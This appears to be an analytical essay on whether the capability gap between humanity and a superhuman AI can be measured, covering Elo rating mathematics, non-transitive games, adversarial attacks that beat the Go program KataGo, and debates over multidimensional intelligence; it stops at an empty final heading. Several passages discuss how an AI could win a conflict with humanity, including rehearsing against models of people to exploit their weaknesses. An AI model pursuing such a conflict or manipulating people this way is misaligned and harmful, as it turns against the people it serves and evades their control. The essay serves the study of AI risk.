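# Can the capability gap between humanity and a superhuman AI be defined and measured?

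## What is being measured, and how a rating works

The capability gap between humanity and a superhuman AI is the difference between what each can do, to the extent that it affects who would win a conflict. People who argue that such an AI would surely win often reason from chess. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for about two decades. The Elo rating expresses a player's strength as a single number, and the difference between two players' ratings gives a forecast of their results. Nobody has a comparable number for people and machines outside chess. To judge whether one could exist, we need to know what a chess rating is, how players get one, and which features of chess make it possible.

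### The argument from chess engines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a person playing against Stockfish 17, one of the strongest chess engines (programs that choose chess moves), can easily predict who will win but can't predict Stockfish's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does. They make this argument on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, and extend it to AIs that act in the world. As an AI gets smarter, they argue, its particular actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goal.

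Someone can predict how a process will end without being able to predict its steps. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the forum LessWrong, explains this with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. A second machine, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from exactly those probabilities. On each turn, the observer expects the same moves from both machines, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, it probably has a merit that the observer missed, while a strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer forecasts different results only because they believe that Deep Blue is strong and RandomBlue is not.

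It also matters how much stronger one side is. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an earlier essay on the Read the Sequences site, Yudkowsky says that believing Kasparov is a better player than some lesser grandmaster means putting more probability on "Kasparov wins", and that how much more depends on how much better he is. A slightly better player takes slightly more than half the points, so "the AI is smarter" does not imply "the AI would surely win". That conclusion requires the AI to be far enough ahead, and the argument needs some notion of how far that is.

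In the same essay's second example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport, provided that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. Yudkowsky calls that last condition a relation between the friend and the city. Strength therefore depends on the task and the surroundings, and a lead in chess need not carry over to a war or an economy. Lawfare, discussing the book, says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open questions, including whether a misaligned AI (one whose aims differ from what its makers intended) would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

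### Is there a fact, and could anyone find it out?

A gap is well-defined if there is a fact to measure, and measurable if somebody could discover that fact. Some gaps in chess are well-defined but not measurable. If two champions lived a century apart, it makes reasonable sense to ask what one at his peak would have scored against the other in a hundred games, but nobody can arrange the games.

Conversely, a procedure can return a number that corresponds to no fact, and this is easier to miss because the number looks like an ordinary rating. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that ratings still have a unique best fit when results are not transitive, that is, when A usually beats B and B usually beats C but A does not usually beat C. The fitted numbers then depend on who happened to play whom.

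Whether the capability gap between humanity and a superhuman AI can be defined and whether it can be measured are both open questions. The chance that a particular AI would beat particular people in a stated kind of conflict, with stated means on each side, is plausibly well-defined even if nobody can find out what it is. Without those details, the question of how far ahead of humanity the AI is may have no answer.

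### Skill, resources and power

Skill is how well a contestant uses the available resources, such as pieces on a board, thinking time, computer hardware, money, factories and people. Power is what a contestant can bring about with both skill and resources, in a given setting and against given opposition. The outcome of a conflict depends on power. A chess rating is meant to measure skill, and it can do so because chess keeps most other factors equal. Both sides start with the same pieces, and the rules of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), set minimum thinking times. If either player is rated 2400 or higher, the game counts toward ratings only if each side has at least two hours for 60 moves.

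Even in chess, a rating depends partly on computing resources. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer project that plays engines against one another, adjusts its main time limits to one reference processor, according to *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026). A forum member whose processors ran six times faster than an earlier CCRL reference machine pointed out that nearly every program gains strength from the extra speed, some more than others. A CCRL rating therefore describes a program running on particular hardware under a particular time limit. A superhuman AI would be harder to separate from its resources, since more chips would let more copies of it run at once.

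Great skill can also come with very little power. In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, the author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program, would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, choosing their moves together, won one. Both sides in that bet start each game with equal forces. In the comments under CITP Blog's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Ed Felten observed that people could make effectively unlimited numbers of near-perfect chess machines and it would change very little about human existence. A commenter replied that a machine equally good at running a country or picking stocks would be another matter. Both can be right, because how much power a skill gives depends on what the skill is for.

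### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised his system for the United States Chess Federation. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, reduces it to one assumption: a given difference in rating always corresponds to the same expected share of the points, where a win earns one point and a draw half a point. Some of the shape follows at once. Equal players expect half each, the two players' shares add up to one, and the curve must flatten as the stronger player's share nears one. The usual choice of curve is

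$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings and $E_A$ is the score that player A can expect per game. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, as *ArtifactArena* (2026), a contest between artifacts that AI models have built, also notes.

Elo's formula is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, written in different units. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) describes the model, which gives each player a positive strength $\pi$ and sets A's chance of beating B at $\pi_A/(\pi_A+\pi_B)$. Substituting $\pi = 10^{R/400}$ gives Elo's formula. In this model, odds multiply along a chain. If A is a 10-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 10-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 100-to-1 favourite over C. The corresponding rating gaps add, so two gaps of 400 points make one of 800. Elo's system assumes this property, called additivity, but it may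 or may not hold for real contestants.

With a small gap of 70 points, the weaker player's expected score is $1/(1+10^{70/400})$, which is $1/(1+1.50)$, or 0.40. FIDE's conversion table likewise gives .60 and .40 for any gap from 69 to 76 points. That is a real difference over a hundred games, but it doesn't help much in predicting a single game.

### From results to ratings

Nobody observes a rating directly. Chess federations start from a provisional number and correct it as results come in:

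$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K\,(S - E)$$

Here $S$ is the actual score, $E$ is the expected score, and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. FIDE uses a $K$ of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players rated below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. Suppose a player rated 2000 with a $K$ of 20 beats one rated 2200. FIDE's table gives the lower-rated player an expected score of .24, so the win adds about 15 points, while a loss would have subtracted about 5. Upsets move ratings much more than expected results do, so over many games ratings settle roughly where expected and actual scores agree.

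Analysts with the whole record in hand can fit all the ratings at once. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes the standard method for ranking language models, maximum likelihood: choose the ratings under which the results that actually occurred are most probable. In symbols, the analyst maximises

$$\sum \left[\, y \log E + (1-y)\log(1-E) \,\right]$$

over all games, with $y$ equal to 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. With two players the answer comes out by hand. If A takes 64 points from 100 games, the sum is largest at $E = 0.64$, and the rating gap is $400\log_{10}(64/36)$, almost exactly 100 points.

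The method breaks down for a player who never loses. Every increase in that player's rating makes the record more probable, so the fitted rating increases without limit. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* states the condition for finite ratings, which is that however the players are divided into two groups, each group must contain someone who has beaten a member of the other. FIDE's regulations call the rating difference for a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and enter 800 as a notional figure. Statisticians can get a finite rating by assuming in advance how ratings are distributed. *ArtifactArena*, for example, assumes that they scatter around 1000 with a standard deviation of 800. But the size of an unbeaten player's lead then depends a good deal on that assumption. A superhuman opponent might well be unbeaten, in which case its record would show that it was far ahead but not how far.

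A precise rating also requires many games. On one CCRL list, Stockfish 18's rating had a margin of error of 9 points either way even after 5,897 games, and an engine with 463 games had a margin of 21. A first war between humanity and an AI would supply one result, with perhaps no rematch. Someone who gives odds on that war is stating a degree of belief, as is a chess player who is confident in Stockfish, but the chess player's belief is based on a huge record of finished games.

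### An engine against the best human

A forum post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, puts Stockfish at 3700 against the human record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. The gap is 818 rating points. Since $10^{818/400}$ is about 111, the human's expected score is 1/112 of the available points, or 0.9%. That is roughly one point in a hundred games, and by the post's estimate it would come from two draws rather than a win.

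Figures like this make the chess argument persuasive, but they are less reliable than they look. The formula is only a rough guide when the rating gap is this large, and FIDE's table rounds the stronger player's expected score to 1.0 for any gap above 735. titotal's blog post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* calculates a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Carlsen, but adds that the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk.

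A bigger problem is that the two ratings come from separate pools. Carlsen earned his against people, and engines earn theirs against other engines. The link between the pools is thin. In a forum thread, michiguel suggested anchoring the CCRL list to the average of about 16 well-tested engines. Adam Hair, a CCRL member, answered that the project had already matched the average of 14 engines to an older Swedish list in 2006, and that the Swedish ratings were "somewhat connected" to human ones. CCRL later took 100 points off its ratings because most members thought them too high. Hair, in *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*, noted that the starting point has no bearing on statistical accuracy. That is true between engines. Between an engine and Carlsen, the choice of list changes the forecast:

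| Rating used for the engine | Gap to 2882 | Human's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3600 (the post's figure less 100) | 718 | 1.6% |
| 3700 (the post's figure) | 818 | 0.9% |
| 3829 (Stockfish 18, CCRL Chess324 list) | 947 | 0.4% |
| 4093 (Stockfish 18, CCRL Chess960 list) | 1,211 | 0.09% |

The last two rows use the same version of the same program. Chess324 and Chess960 are variants that shuffle the starting position. Carlsen's 2882 is not a rating in either variant, so the calculation is invalid, though the numbers alone don't show this. A rating applies only to one game and one pool of players, and the chess site Lichess tells its users that ratings compare players only within the same pool.

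### Order, differences and zero

Ratings also have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to everyone's rating leaves every forecast unchanged, so a scale can be centred on any number. *ArtifactArena* centres its ratings on 1000, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* centres its own on 1500, and Hair asked what people would think of setting the top engine to 0. So Stockfish's rating of 3700 and Carlsen's of 2882 do not mean that Stockfish is 1.3 times as good.

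An ordinal scale records only order, like finishing places in a race, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, differences are also meaningful, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Narens (1981) defines an interval scale as one where every correct assignment of numbers can be obtained from any other by multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant. Elo ratings work as an interval scale as long as the model fits, because equal differences then mean equal odds anywhere on the list.

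Felten points out that one could exponentiate every rating and forecast from ratios instead of differences, with identical predictions. Computer chess improved along a roughly straight line for decades in Elo points, but the same history would be an exponential curve on the other scale. One of his readers concluded that only the ordering of players is real and any number put on it is arbitrary. The reader is right that whether a gap looks "huge" or "small" depends on the choice of scale. But the conclusion goes too far, because a rating difference also gives odds, which are the same on either scale and can be proved wrong by further games, whereas an ordering only identifies the favourite.

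In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. If one contestant plans better and the other persuades better, neither is ahead until somebody weighs planning against persuasion. The Stockfish post shows an example from chess, a position in which White has extra pieces but no way through. A beginner can tell that it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White. Dominance means being at least as good everywhere and better somewhere, so Stockfish does not dominate the beginner when they are compared on every kind of position. The beginner still has no chance if they are compared on games won.

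The post concludes that an AI could win a fight for control of the future without outperforming people at everything. This is a sound objection to the view that an AI would have to be dominant first, but it doesn't establish which weaknesses an AI could have and still win. In chess, game results determine how much each weakness matters, and thousands of results are available. For a conflict with humanity, someone would have to decide beforehand how much weight to give each weakness.

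A measurement of the capability gap would therefore have to:

1. test whether one scale can rank the contestants at all;
2. combine many separate abilities into one comparison;
3. fix who counts as humanity, and with what tools, time and organisation;
4. read the AI's abilities from tests that exist;
5. convert a difference in skill into odds of winning, given each side's resources;
6. produce the estimate before any conflict takes place.

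## Testing whether one number can rank the contestants

Humanity and a superhuman AI have no record of past contests that would give the odds between them. A scale lets people infer those odds from how each did against others. Forecasts about a superhuman AI often rely on a chain of such results, in which the AI beats a program that beats the experts, who beat everyone else. The inference is sound only if results combine along the chain in a particular way, and anyone with a table of results can check whether they do.

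### Cycles

Suppose one player always plays rock, another always paper and a third always scissors. Every game between them has a certain winner, but each player beats one opponent, loses to the other and takes half the points overall. Elo therefore gives all three the same rating and predicts an even contest for every pair, as Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, calls the ratings in such games "entirely uninformative". More games would not help, because any ratings that put paper above rock and scissors above paper would also put scissors above rock, even though rock beats scissors.

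Results with no such cycle are transitive, so the contestants can be put in order. Forecasting odds from rating differences also requires additivity, Elo's assumption that rating gaps add and odds multiply along a chain of contestants.

### Transitive but not additive

Lanctot and colleagues give an example with three players. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time, so the order is clear and there is no cycle. Someone who had seen only the first two results would multiply their odds, 1.22 to 1 and 1.08 to 1, to get 1.32 to 1, which gives A a 57% chance against C. In rating points, the first two gaps are 35 and 14, which add up to 49, but a 90% score corresponds to a gap of 382.

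Adding the games between A and C to the data helps only partly. If every pair plays equally often, the maximum-likelihood ratings are the ones that reproduce each player's total score, and they give these forecasts:

| Pair | True win rate | Chained from the first two | Elo fitted to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 55% | 67% |
| B against C | 52% | 52% | 64% |
| A against C | 90% | 57% | 78% |

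Fitting a single scale makes every forecast wrong by the same 12 percentage points, so even the two close match-ups look lopsided.

The fit also depends on who else is in the pool. Suppose several more players join who perform exactly like B. Most games now involve a B, so the fit has to match those games closely, even if it misses the few between A and C. Lanctot and colleagues calculate that with ten copies of B, the forecast for A against C drops to about 63%, although A still wins 90% of their games. As the number of copies grows, the forecast falls toward the 57% that chaining gives. This problem arises in practice because near-copies are common wherever developers save a program at successive stages of training.

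Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when the pool has no cycles. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows this with a family of examples with three players. In one, the first player beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the second beats the third 90% of the time. If each pair plays once, the first player averages 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 points and the second averages 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. Elo therefore rates the second player higher and predicts that the second will usually beat the first, even though the first wins 60% of the games between them. Similarly, an AI that beat weak opponents very reliably could be rated above a group of people who beat it slightly more than half the time.

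### Two numbers for each player

Bertrand and colleagues' remedy is to give each player two numbers. Their method, the disc decomposition, goes as follows:

1. Put the win rate $p$ of every pair into a table and replace each one with its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under Elo, every entry in this table would be a difference between two ratings.
2. Split the table into a sum of simpler tables. In each of these, player $i$ has two numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the entry for $i$ against $j$ is $u_i v_j - v_i u_j$. A standard theorem of linear algebra guarantees that the split exists.
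3. For each simpler table, plot every player as a point with coordinates $u$ and $v$. If the outline around all the points encloses the origin, the table is one big cycle. If the origin lies outside, the table ranks the players without any cycle. At most one table in the sum can be of this ranking kind.
4. Look at the largest table. If it ranks the players, call the game transitive.

For a table that ranks the players, the win rate takes the form

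$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(v_i v_j (s_i - s_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $s_i = u_i/v_i$ is the player's strength and $v_i$ is a quantity that Bertrand and colleagues call consistency. If everyone's consistency is 1, the formula is Elo's in other units. Highly consistent players reliably beat anyone weaker and reliably lose to anyone stronger. Players with low consistency stay close to even against everybody.

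This fits the example of A, B and C exactly. One solution sets the consistency of A and C at 1 and that of B at 0.13, with strengths of 2.20 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. B is well below A and well above C in strength, but B's games are so close to coin flips that the results barely show it. A scale with only one number per player can represent those near-even results only as small differences in strength.

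Bertrand and colleagues tried the method on 4.7 million chess games between strong players on Lichess and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. To reduce noise, they kept only pairs who had played each other often. With more than 80 games per pair, the chess players in the main table could all be ranked without a cycle. The StarCraft II results were less clear even with more than 200 games per pair, though they still class both games as transitive. People who play each other 80 times online are mostly active players of similar strength, so the chess result covers a narrow range of players and is weak evidence about games between the very strong and the very weak.

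The researchers also hid a fifth of the results in tables of games between game-playing programs and used several rating methods to predict them. On average the disc decomposition did better than Elo, and its advantage was largest in games with many cycles. On an artificial game that was purely cyclic, Elo's typical error was about 28 percentage points and the disc decomposition's was close to zero. But when they blended that game half and half with a pure Elo game, the disc decomposition hardly improved on Elo with one pair of numbers per player. Adding a second pair reduced the typical error from about 19 points to 5. A contestant described by four numbers has no overall rank, so whether it is "ahead" depends on the opponent.

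### Where cycles occur

How much this matters for a superhuman AI depends on whether cycles persist at high levels of skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that they mostly don't. They picture all the possible strategies for a game as a spinning top, with height representing strength and width representing the amount of cycling. Strategies that lose to everything are at the bottom, a few that beat nearly everything are at the top, and many styles that counter one another are in the wide middle.

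To measure the width, the researchers found a mixture of strategies that no single strategy can beat on average (a Nash equilibrium) and put every strategy in that mixture into a first cluster. They then removed those strategies and repeated the procedure on the rest. If a game has no cycles, each cluster holds one strategy. Rock, paper and scissors would all fall into the same cluster. For most of their games, the researchers sampled about 1,000 programs, from shallow to deep searchers, including some that tried to lose. All nine real games they examined, including Connect Four, StarCraft II and 3×3 Go, showed the bulge in the middle and the narrowing above it.

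They also proved that the middle can be enormous, since full-sized Go contains a cycle at least $2^{1000}$ strategies long. The proof relies on hypothetical players who use their early moves to signal an identity number to each other and then deliberately win or lose according to a prearranged list. Sensible people don't play like that, so the theorem doesn't show that competent players would ever run into such cycles.

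In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play. Using more than a billion online games, they grouped the players by rating, measured cluster sizes and counted cycles of three. Both measures peaked among players rated between 1300 and 1700. In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

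These human results are weaker evidence than the size of the data suggests. The contestants in both analyses are rating bands, so two players with opposite styles count as one if their ratings are similar. Where two bands had no games between them, both teams used Elo's prediction instead, which can never contain a cycle. Games are scarcest at the extremes of the rating range, so some of the narrowing at the top may come from the method.

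Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three strong versions of AlphaZero, all from the same training run, that they trained to play xiangqi. Each version beat the next in the cycle, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. With about 100 games per pair, the 54% could easily be luck, and there is much better evidence from Go.

### The Go programs that lose to a bad player

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far above the best humans in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing themselves. The adversary instead played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of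 KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained a second adversary, which let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

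The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes it much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs. Top professionals beat those amateurs, KataGo beats the professionals, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle. A 97.3% score against KataGo would place the adversary about 620 points above it, and the amateurs who beat the adversary would have to be rated higher still.

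People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. The project's page *Human games* records that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have used the same attack to beat several other leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these defeats with the view of Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, that Go AI was an "entity that cannot be defeated".

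### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with the ring trick already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training against the updated KataGo, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One of the others alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that the defender met a new adversary each time. The other replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, in case the older design was to blame. In every case they trained new adversaries against the finished defender:

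| Defence | Positions per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from an adversary that exploited a different kind of weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The other adversaries all used some form of ring. Tseng and colleagues remark that these variants look much alike to a human and are about equally easy to answer, but a defence against one did not work against the next.

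Each defence did make attacks take more computing, and the adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when that defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Training against any one known attack also takes relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, and that programs that learn during play might do better than those that don't.

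In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a head start of two stones. He lost the first game, according to the Chinese newspaper report 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), but won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, according to the Korean reporter 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Shin seems to have won by playing good Go. A month later Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, recommended a different approach. He told livestream viewers that people could now beat even the best programs by "playing dumb", which meant making messy moves until the program follows along and collapses. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) adds that this can work even when the program gets nine free stones. Ke's claim came without game records, but it fits what Pelrine did and suggests that the weakness remained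 four years after its discovery.

In ordinary play, one of the best humans needs a handicap of about two stones to compete with KataGo, while an amateur who knows the trick has beaten it after giving it nine. The program versions and playing conditions differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, the choice of strategy appears to matter more than the entire gap in ordinary skill between the best human and KataGo.

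### Can a wide enough gap swallow the cycles?

Cycles may matter only between near-equals. A beginner will lose to a grandmaster whatever style the beginner chooses. Suppose an awkward match-up cuts the stronger side's lead by 200 rating points. If the lead was 100 points, the stronger side's expected score drops from 64% to 36%. If it was 800, the score drops only from 99% to 97%. If so, cycles would matter little for a superhuman AI that was very far ahead, and the narrow tip of the spinning top supports this view.

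The Go results show that an awkward match-up can lower a player's effective rating by far more than 200 points. KataGo's lead over amateurs was enormous, and the adversary's trick was enough to overcome a lead of that size. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the expectation that results among very strong programs would be mostly transitive.

The two findings are compatible if KataGo is further from perfect play than it looks. A perfect Go player could never lose overall across a pair of games with the colours reversed, so cycles must vanish at the very top, as Czarnecki and colleagues expect. But beating every human shows only that a program is better than every human's ordinary play, which may be far from perfect. In the board game Hex, this distance can be measured because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set MoHex's rating to zero and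 could see how far below it every other program stood. Nobody has a perfect player of Go or of war to use for the same comparison.

A rough way to test a program for weak match-ups is to train an opponent specifically to beat it and see how often that opponent wins. When Li and colleagues did this in xiangqi, the opponent won 25.5% of games against a standard AlphaZero program but only 8.4% against JiangJun, which they had trained against a varied population of rivals. JiangJun also won more than 99% of its games against people, so training for fewer weak match-ups did not require giving up strength. This is some evidence that AI developers could reduce such weaknesses if they tried, though a better opponent might beat JiangJun more than 8.4% of the time.

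### What a real conflict would share with these games

The spinning top describes games that people choose to play. Czarnecki and colleagues explain its shape by what keeps players interested: practice has to improve results, and different styles have to be viable. Nobody selected war or economic competition for being enjoyable, so this reason to expect the shape doesn't apply to them. One of the games that failed to show it was Blotto, in which two commanders secretly divide equal forces among several battlefields and the larger force takes each field. Blotto's clusters keep growing toward the top, because strong play means mixing unpredictably among more and more plans. The game also limits what skill can achieve, because no opponent can do better than even, on average, against a commander who randomises correctly. People find it hard to randomise that well, and a real AI and its opponents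 would rarely have equal forces, but a conflict has some of Blotto's structure to the extent that it involves hidden choices about where to commit resources.

Open-ended conflict also allows far more strategies than any board game. Czarnecki and colleagues' proof implies that the longer two sides can interact before the outcome is settled, the longer the cycles that must exist somewhere among their strategies. This makes it more likely that some strategy would beat the AI, though humanity would still have to find it.

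In Go, the attackers had advantages that people might lack in a war. They had an unchanging copy of their opponent, could play it as often as they liked and could lose without consequence while they learned. Developers who still had a copy of a dangerous AI could search it for weaknesses in much the same way, but only in settings they could simulate, and a war is much harder to simulate than a game of Go. An AI that noticed an attack and adapted would also be a harder target than a frozen network. A trick might work against it only once, although one success could be enough in a conflict.

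The AI could also search for match-ups that humans lose. People change slowly and have left vast records of their behaviour, so an AI could rehearse against models of them. It could also practise on individuals. An AI that was no better than humans at most things could then win by exploiting a few human weaknesses that nobody had noticed, just as the adversary beat KataGo while playing Go badly. Cycles therefore make the forecast less certain in both directions.

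Rating an AI against humanity requires at least two figures, its average result and its result against the opponent best suited to beat it. The second is much harder to get, because a failed search for weaknesses doesn't show that there are none. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it constantly, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses until a program searched for them in 2022.

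## Combining many abilities into one comparison

There are no past contests between humanity and a superhuman AI to rate, so any comparison has to start from separate abilities, such as planning, writing software, persuading people and handling objects. An AI may be far ahead on some of these and behind on others. Saying who is ahead overall requires deciding how to combine the abilities, and some critics argue that no way of combining them is better than any other.

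### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. The New Atlantis quotes his essay with approval and repeats his argument that nobody can rank animals as different as a parrot, a cat, an octopus and a blue whale from least to most intelligent, which should be possible if intelligence were one quantity. Zoologists measure many kinds of thinking but have no common measure for them. The magazine adds that dogs read human voices and gestures in ways that chimpanzees can't, while crows use tools in ways that dogs can't, so it makes little sense to ask which of the three is the most intelligent.

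The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection more fully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define a system's general intelligence by how many kinds of goals it can use information to reach, and in how many kinds of environment. They then imagine measuring it by sorting all cognitive tasks into types, giving each type a weight, scoring a system on every type and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at something important. They argue that if one such procedure, Model X, gives a system a score of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

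A longer list of tasks would not help, in their view, because humans also succeed at only a small part of the range of possible tasks. People cannot sense electric fields in water, and most of their plans would fail immediately in the deep sea. A list without human bias would have to include such tasks, and nobody could say how much weight they should get.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman performance in unexpected patterns, sometimes within one domain. KataGo fits this description well, since it is superhuman at Go but vulnerable to the ring trick. They conclude that a ridiculous mistake does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test also does not show that a machine has broad ability, even if it does for people.

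Their argument against using a single number for intelligence in general is strong. But the capability gap is narrower, since an ability counts only if it affects who would win a conflict. Nobody has to decide how much sensing electric fields is worth in the abstract. Once a conflict is described in enough detail, it is a fact that some abilities matter more than others, and Model X and Model Y can't both be right about which ones do. However, people may not know the right weights, and a vaguely described conflict has no right weights.

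### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the premise of the objection. On their book's website, they answer "No" to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* and cite the computer scientist Ernest Davis's "Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence" as an example of the criticism. They also grant that more computing power may not always produce smarter AIs and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. They reply that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans are far ahead of chimpanzees. They argue that a superintelligence could have its own limits and complications and still be just as far ahead of humans.

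Kevin Kelly's list of animals leaves out humans. If it included them, people still couldn't say whether the parrot belongs above the cat, but they could easily say which species decides what happens to the others. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees therefore refutes the claim that differences in ability can never add up to a decisive lead. It doesn't show that a particular AI would have the kind of lead over humans that humans have over chimpanzees, rather than differing from humans as crows differ from dogs.

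The comparison also relies on knowing, in hindsight, that language and cooperation mattered more than strength or climbing. An observer two million years ago with a full table of test scores would have had to guess which abilities would matter most. Much of the human lead comes from large groups with accumulated knowledge, not from single people, so its size depends on whether "humanity" means one person or a whole society.

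Daniel Reeves, in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, goes further and calls the objection a quibble. Reeves borrows a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine could be larger than a human because "largeness" might mean height, volume or weight, and humans differ on all three. Some machines are obviously larger than people, and Reeves thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, will likewise arrive at some point. Reeves would define that point as when people can no longer find ways in which AI is less capable than they are. It may be hard to identify, just as it is hard to identify the day on which a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee.

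Reeves's argument about danger doesn't depend on this definition. Chimpanzees may still beat humans at a few narrow tasks, but at some point those advantages stopped mattering, and chimpanzees survive because humans let them.

The parody works because very large machines are usually large in every sense. A crane is taller, heavier and bulkier than a person. A kilometre of fishing line is much longer than a person but much lighter, so whether it is "larger" depends on the purpose. Reeves is right that having many dimensions doesn't make an AI safe. But someone who says that an AI would surely win also needs evidence that it would be ahead on nearly every dimension, as the crane is.

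Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who helped Reeves develop the argument, still disagrees with part of it. Easwaran expects even very skilled AIs to keep doing some things that look stupid and really are bad for them. He thinks they will learn to avoid many of their weak areas, as people learn to turn on the light before entering a dark room, but that a system attempting something big will run into tasks it does very badly. In his view, this makes a smooth, effortless victory for the AI less likely but doesn't remove the existential risk.

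### A parable about chess

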